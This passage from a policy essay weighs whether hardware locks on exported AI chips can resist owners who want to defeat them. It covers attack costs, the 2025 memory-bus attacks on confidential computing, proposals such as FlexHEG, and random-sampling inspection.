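The small circuit costs about twice as much in total as the program, because it needs 10,000 repetitions, but both come to only a few per cent of what the chips are worth. On a console a $1,000 modification would deter nearly everyone. Here it is about 3% of the price of the chip. To make the attack unprofitable for this owner through the cost per chip alone, the designers would have to raise it to

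$$c = v - \frac{F}{N} = 35{,}000 - \frac{10{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000} = \$34{,}000$$

Microsoft's target for the Xbox One was about $600. That figure and $34,000 are each roughly the price of the machine, but $34,000 buys much more laboratory time.

Repeating the work on every chip also takes time and may destroy some of the chips. If each chip takes two hours, the cluster takes 20,000 hours, or a year's work for ten technicians, while the chips lose value. If the work destroys one chip in ten, the owner loses another $35 million of hardware. The lost time and chips might matter more to a state than the $10 million does, because a state can hire more researchers more easily than it can replace chips it isn't allowed to buy.

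If one method works on all chips, an attacker doesn't have to repeat the work on each one. Designers of governance hardware should therefore worry first about flaws that all the chips share, and then about how long each repetition takes. Huizenga's text would have Commerce make this calculation by estimating the cost of tampering with the chips "at-scale".

We can't tell from the cost of an attack whether the owner will attempt it. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that they would still deter large data centres, whose owners would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. That holds only if each chip takes separate work to fake, rather than one program working on all of them. Separate work is probably needed when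 the key is locked inside the chip.

### A cheap device on a server's memory

Attacks published in 2025 show how far chip makers' current protections fall short of this use. Intel and AMD sell server processors with confidential computing, which encrypts a program's memory so that the company running the server can't read it. The processor can also sign an attestation to show a remote customer that the protection is on.

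| Attack | Access needed | Reported cost | Assurance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Battering RAM* | A device on the server's memory bus | About $50 | Secrecy of memory that Intel's chips protect, and AMD's proof that a protected machine started correctly |
| *WireTap* | The same | Under $1,000 | Intel's attestation, because the researchers extracted a signing key |
| *TEE.fail* | The same, on newer memory | Under $1,000 | Intel's attestation and the secrecy of programs on AMD's chips |

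A group from KU Leuven and the universities of Birmingham and Durham made *Battering RAM*, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University led the other two. All three attacks also assume that the attacker controls the server's software, as its owner does. They work because the encryption lacks freshness protection. Intel and AMD dropped this protection on servers largely because checking hundreds of gigabytes would take too much space and time. Microsoft had made a similar choice when it fully protected only four of the Xbox 360's 512 megabytes of memory.

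Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise their products will resist physical attacks of this kind. That answer is defensible for a cloud customer, who mainly fears hackers and curious administrators and can choose a provider with good physical security. It does not help a regulator, because the regulator's opponent is the owner, who has physical access to the chips. Chen's team at Microsoft assumed the same kind of opponent when it designed the Xbox One.

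The attacks don't show that anyone can read the identity key of an Nvidia GPU. Such a GPU has its main memory inside the same package as the processor, where a device in a memory socket can't reach it. But *TEE.fail* also used its forged attestations to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing, which relies on the server's main processor as well as the GPU. The Foundation for American Innovation wants location checks to run inside "existing confidential computing environments". The 2025 attacks don't reach a check that runs inside the GPU, but if the check runs on the server's main processor, the owner could defeat it with equipment costing less than a thirtieth of the price of one chip.

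### Who expects the lock to hold

Supporters of governance hardware mostly present it as an alternative to blocking exports. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a CNAS report, Aarne, Fist and Withers argue that many commercial chips already have much of what is needed. Their examples include the iPhone, which rejects unapproved apps, and multiplayer games that use a security chip in the player's PC to prevent cheating. They accept that the security of these chips would have to improve before a government could rely on it against a capable opponent.

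Those examples show that companies can build such locks and sell them by the million, but a game publisher can tolerate some cheating. About 1.4% of Wii owners installed the Homebrew Channel, and Nintendo's business survived. If owners removed the limits from 1.4% of a million exported AI chips, that would be 14,000 chips, more than the cluster in the example contains, and one buyer might own them all.

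Kulp and colleagues at RAND looked for features that would let the government exempt some chips from export controls. Besides offline licensing, they describe a "fixed set", in which each chip can exchange data at high speed only with a small group of others chosen by the manufacturer. A buyer could run modest programs but could not combine thousands of chips to train a large model. The design takes advantage of the difference between breaking one chip and breaking many, since the owner would have to defeat the limit on every chip in a cluster before the cluster was useful for such training.

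The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a more ambitious proposal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) proposes adding a second processor that monitors the AI chip and enforces agreed rules, with a tamper-resistant enclosure around both. Rival countries could examine the design and update the rules by agreement, and each could prove it was keeping to a treaty without revealing its models. The enclosure would protect wires that a console leaves exposed. But whoever can approve an update for every chip holds a secret as valuable as Sony's signing key, so the countries would have to share control of it.

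Critics doubt that any of this would work on an unwilling owner. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* calls location technology brittle and untested at scale, and says that owners can easily fool methods that rely on the chip's own report of its position or on the layout of the network. It compares the act with the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip of the 1990s that gave officials a way to read messages and was used in only one commercial phone. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, raised a different objection in August 2025. He argued that kill switches would be a gift to hackers, which assumes that outsiders could use them against the owner.

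The critics' first objection is strong when the chips' owner is a state that keeps inspectors out. Such an owner has money, time and spare chips, and a regulator can't repair a boot ROM from abroad. An export ban leaves the buyer with no chip to attack, so a failure of the lock does more damage than the failure of one paragraph in a regulation. The objection is weaker when the owner is a cloud company in Malaysia that wants to keep buying from Nvidia. Even a breakable lock can deter that company if it expects more trouble from breaking the lock than from following the rules.

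A lock on an AI chip may also not have to last as long as one on a console. Nvidia releases a new generation about every year, and a lock that resisted attack for five years would cover most of a chip's useful life. The Xbox One resisted attack for more than ten years, but most consoles lasted less than two and a half, and nobody has yet tested how an AI chip would compare.

### Seals and inspectors

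A tamper-evident chip, which shows afterwards that someone has opened it, may be enough for a regulator even if the chip is not tamper-proof. The seal on a medicine bottle works this way. Seals did little for console makers, because a player who broke one to install a modchip lost only the warranty.

Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a fraction $m$ of the chips have been altered and inspectors choose $n$ at random, the chance that they find at least one is about

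$$P = 1 - (1 - m)^n$$

In the cluster of 10,000, suppose that the owner has altered 500 chips, or 5%. A random sample of 60 then finds at least one with a probability of

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$$

Shavit's proposal relies on the same effect. Someone who needs thousands of altered chips has a harder time hiding them among the rest than someone who needs one.

The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise an altered chip. If they recognise only half, the chance falls to about 78%. Harrison and colleagues found little research on how subtle a board attack can be or how reliably the proposed sensors and scans would detect one. Most scans compare a board with a known good example, and normal variations between boards can hide a small change or cause a false alarm. An enclosure that senses a break-in and erases the chip's keys would avoid some of these problems, because the inspector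 would only have to check that the chip can still sign a message. Banks have long used security modules built this way.

Inspectors also have to see the real chips. According to Exame, US prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspections while equipment worth about $510 million, more than the chips in the example cluster would cost, went to China within weeks in 2025. No court has yet tested the claim. A signed reply from each chip would expose a replica, which has no key. But *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the bill's audits are "periodic", so an owner who knows the date can move things before the auditors arrive. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, wants random or short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections.

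IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using reply times as the first check, then sending inspectors or asking for a video tour when something looks wrong. This would save visits, although an owner might stage the video, and reply times reveal little about chips still in a warehouse or on a ship. The two methods also complement each other. If a smuggler copies a chip's key before sending the chip away, the copy can answer from the right country, but an inspector will find an empty slot. If the smuggler doesn't copy the key, the replies stop, and inspectors know where to look first.
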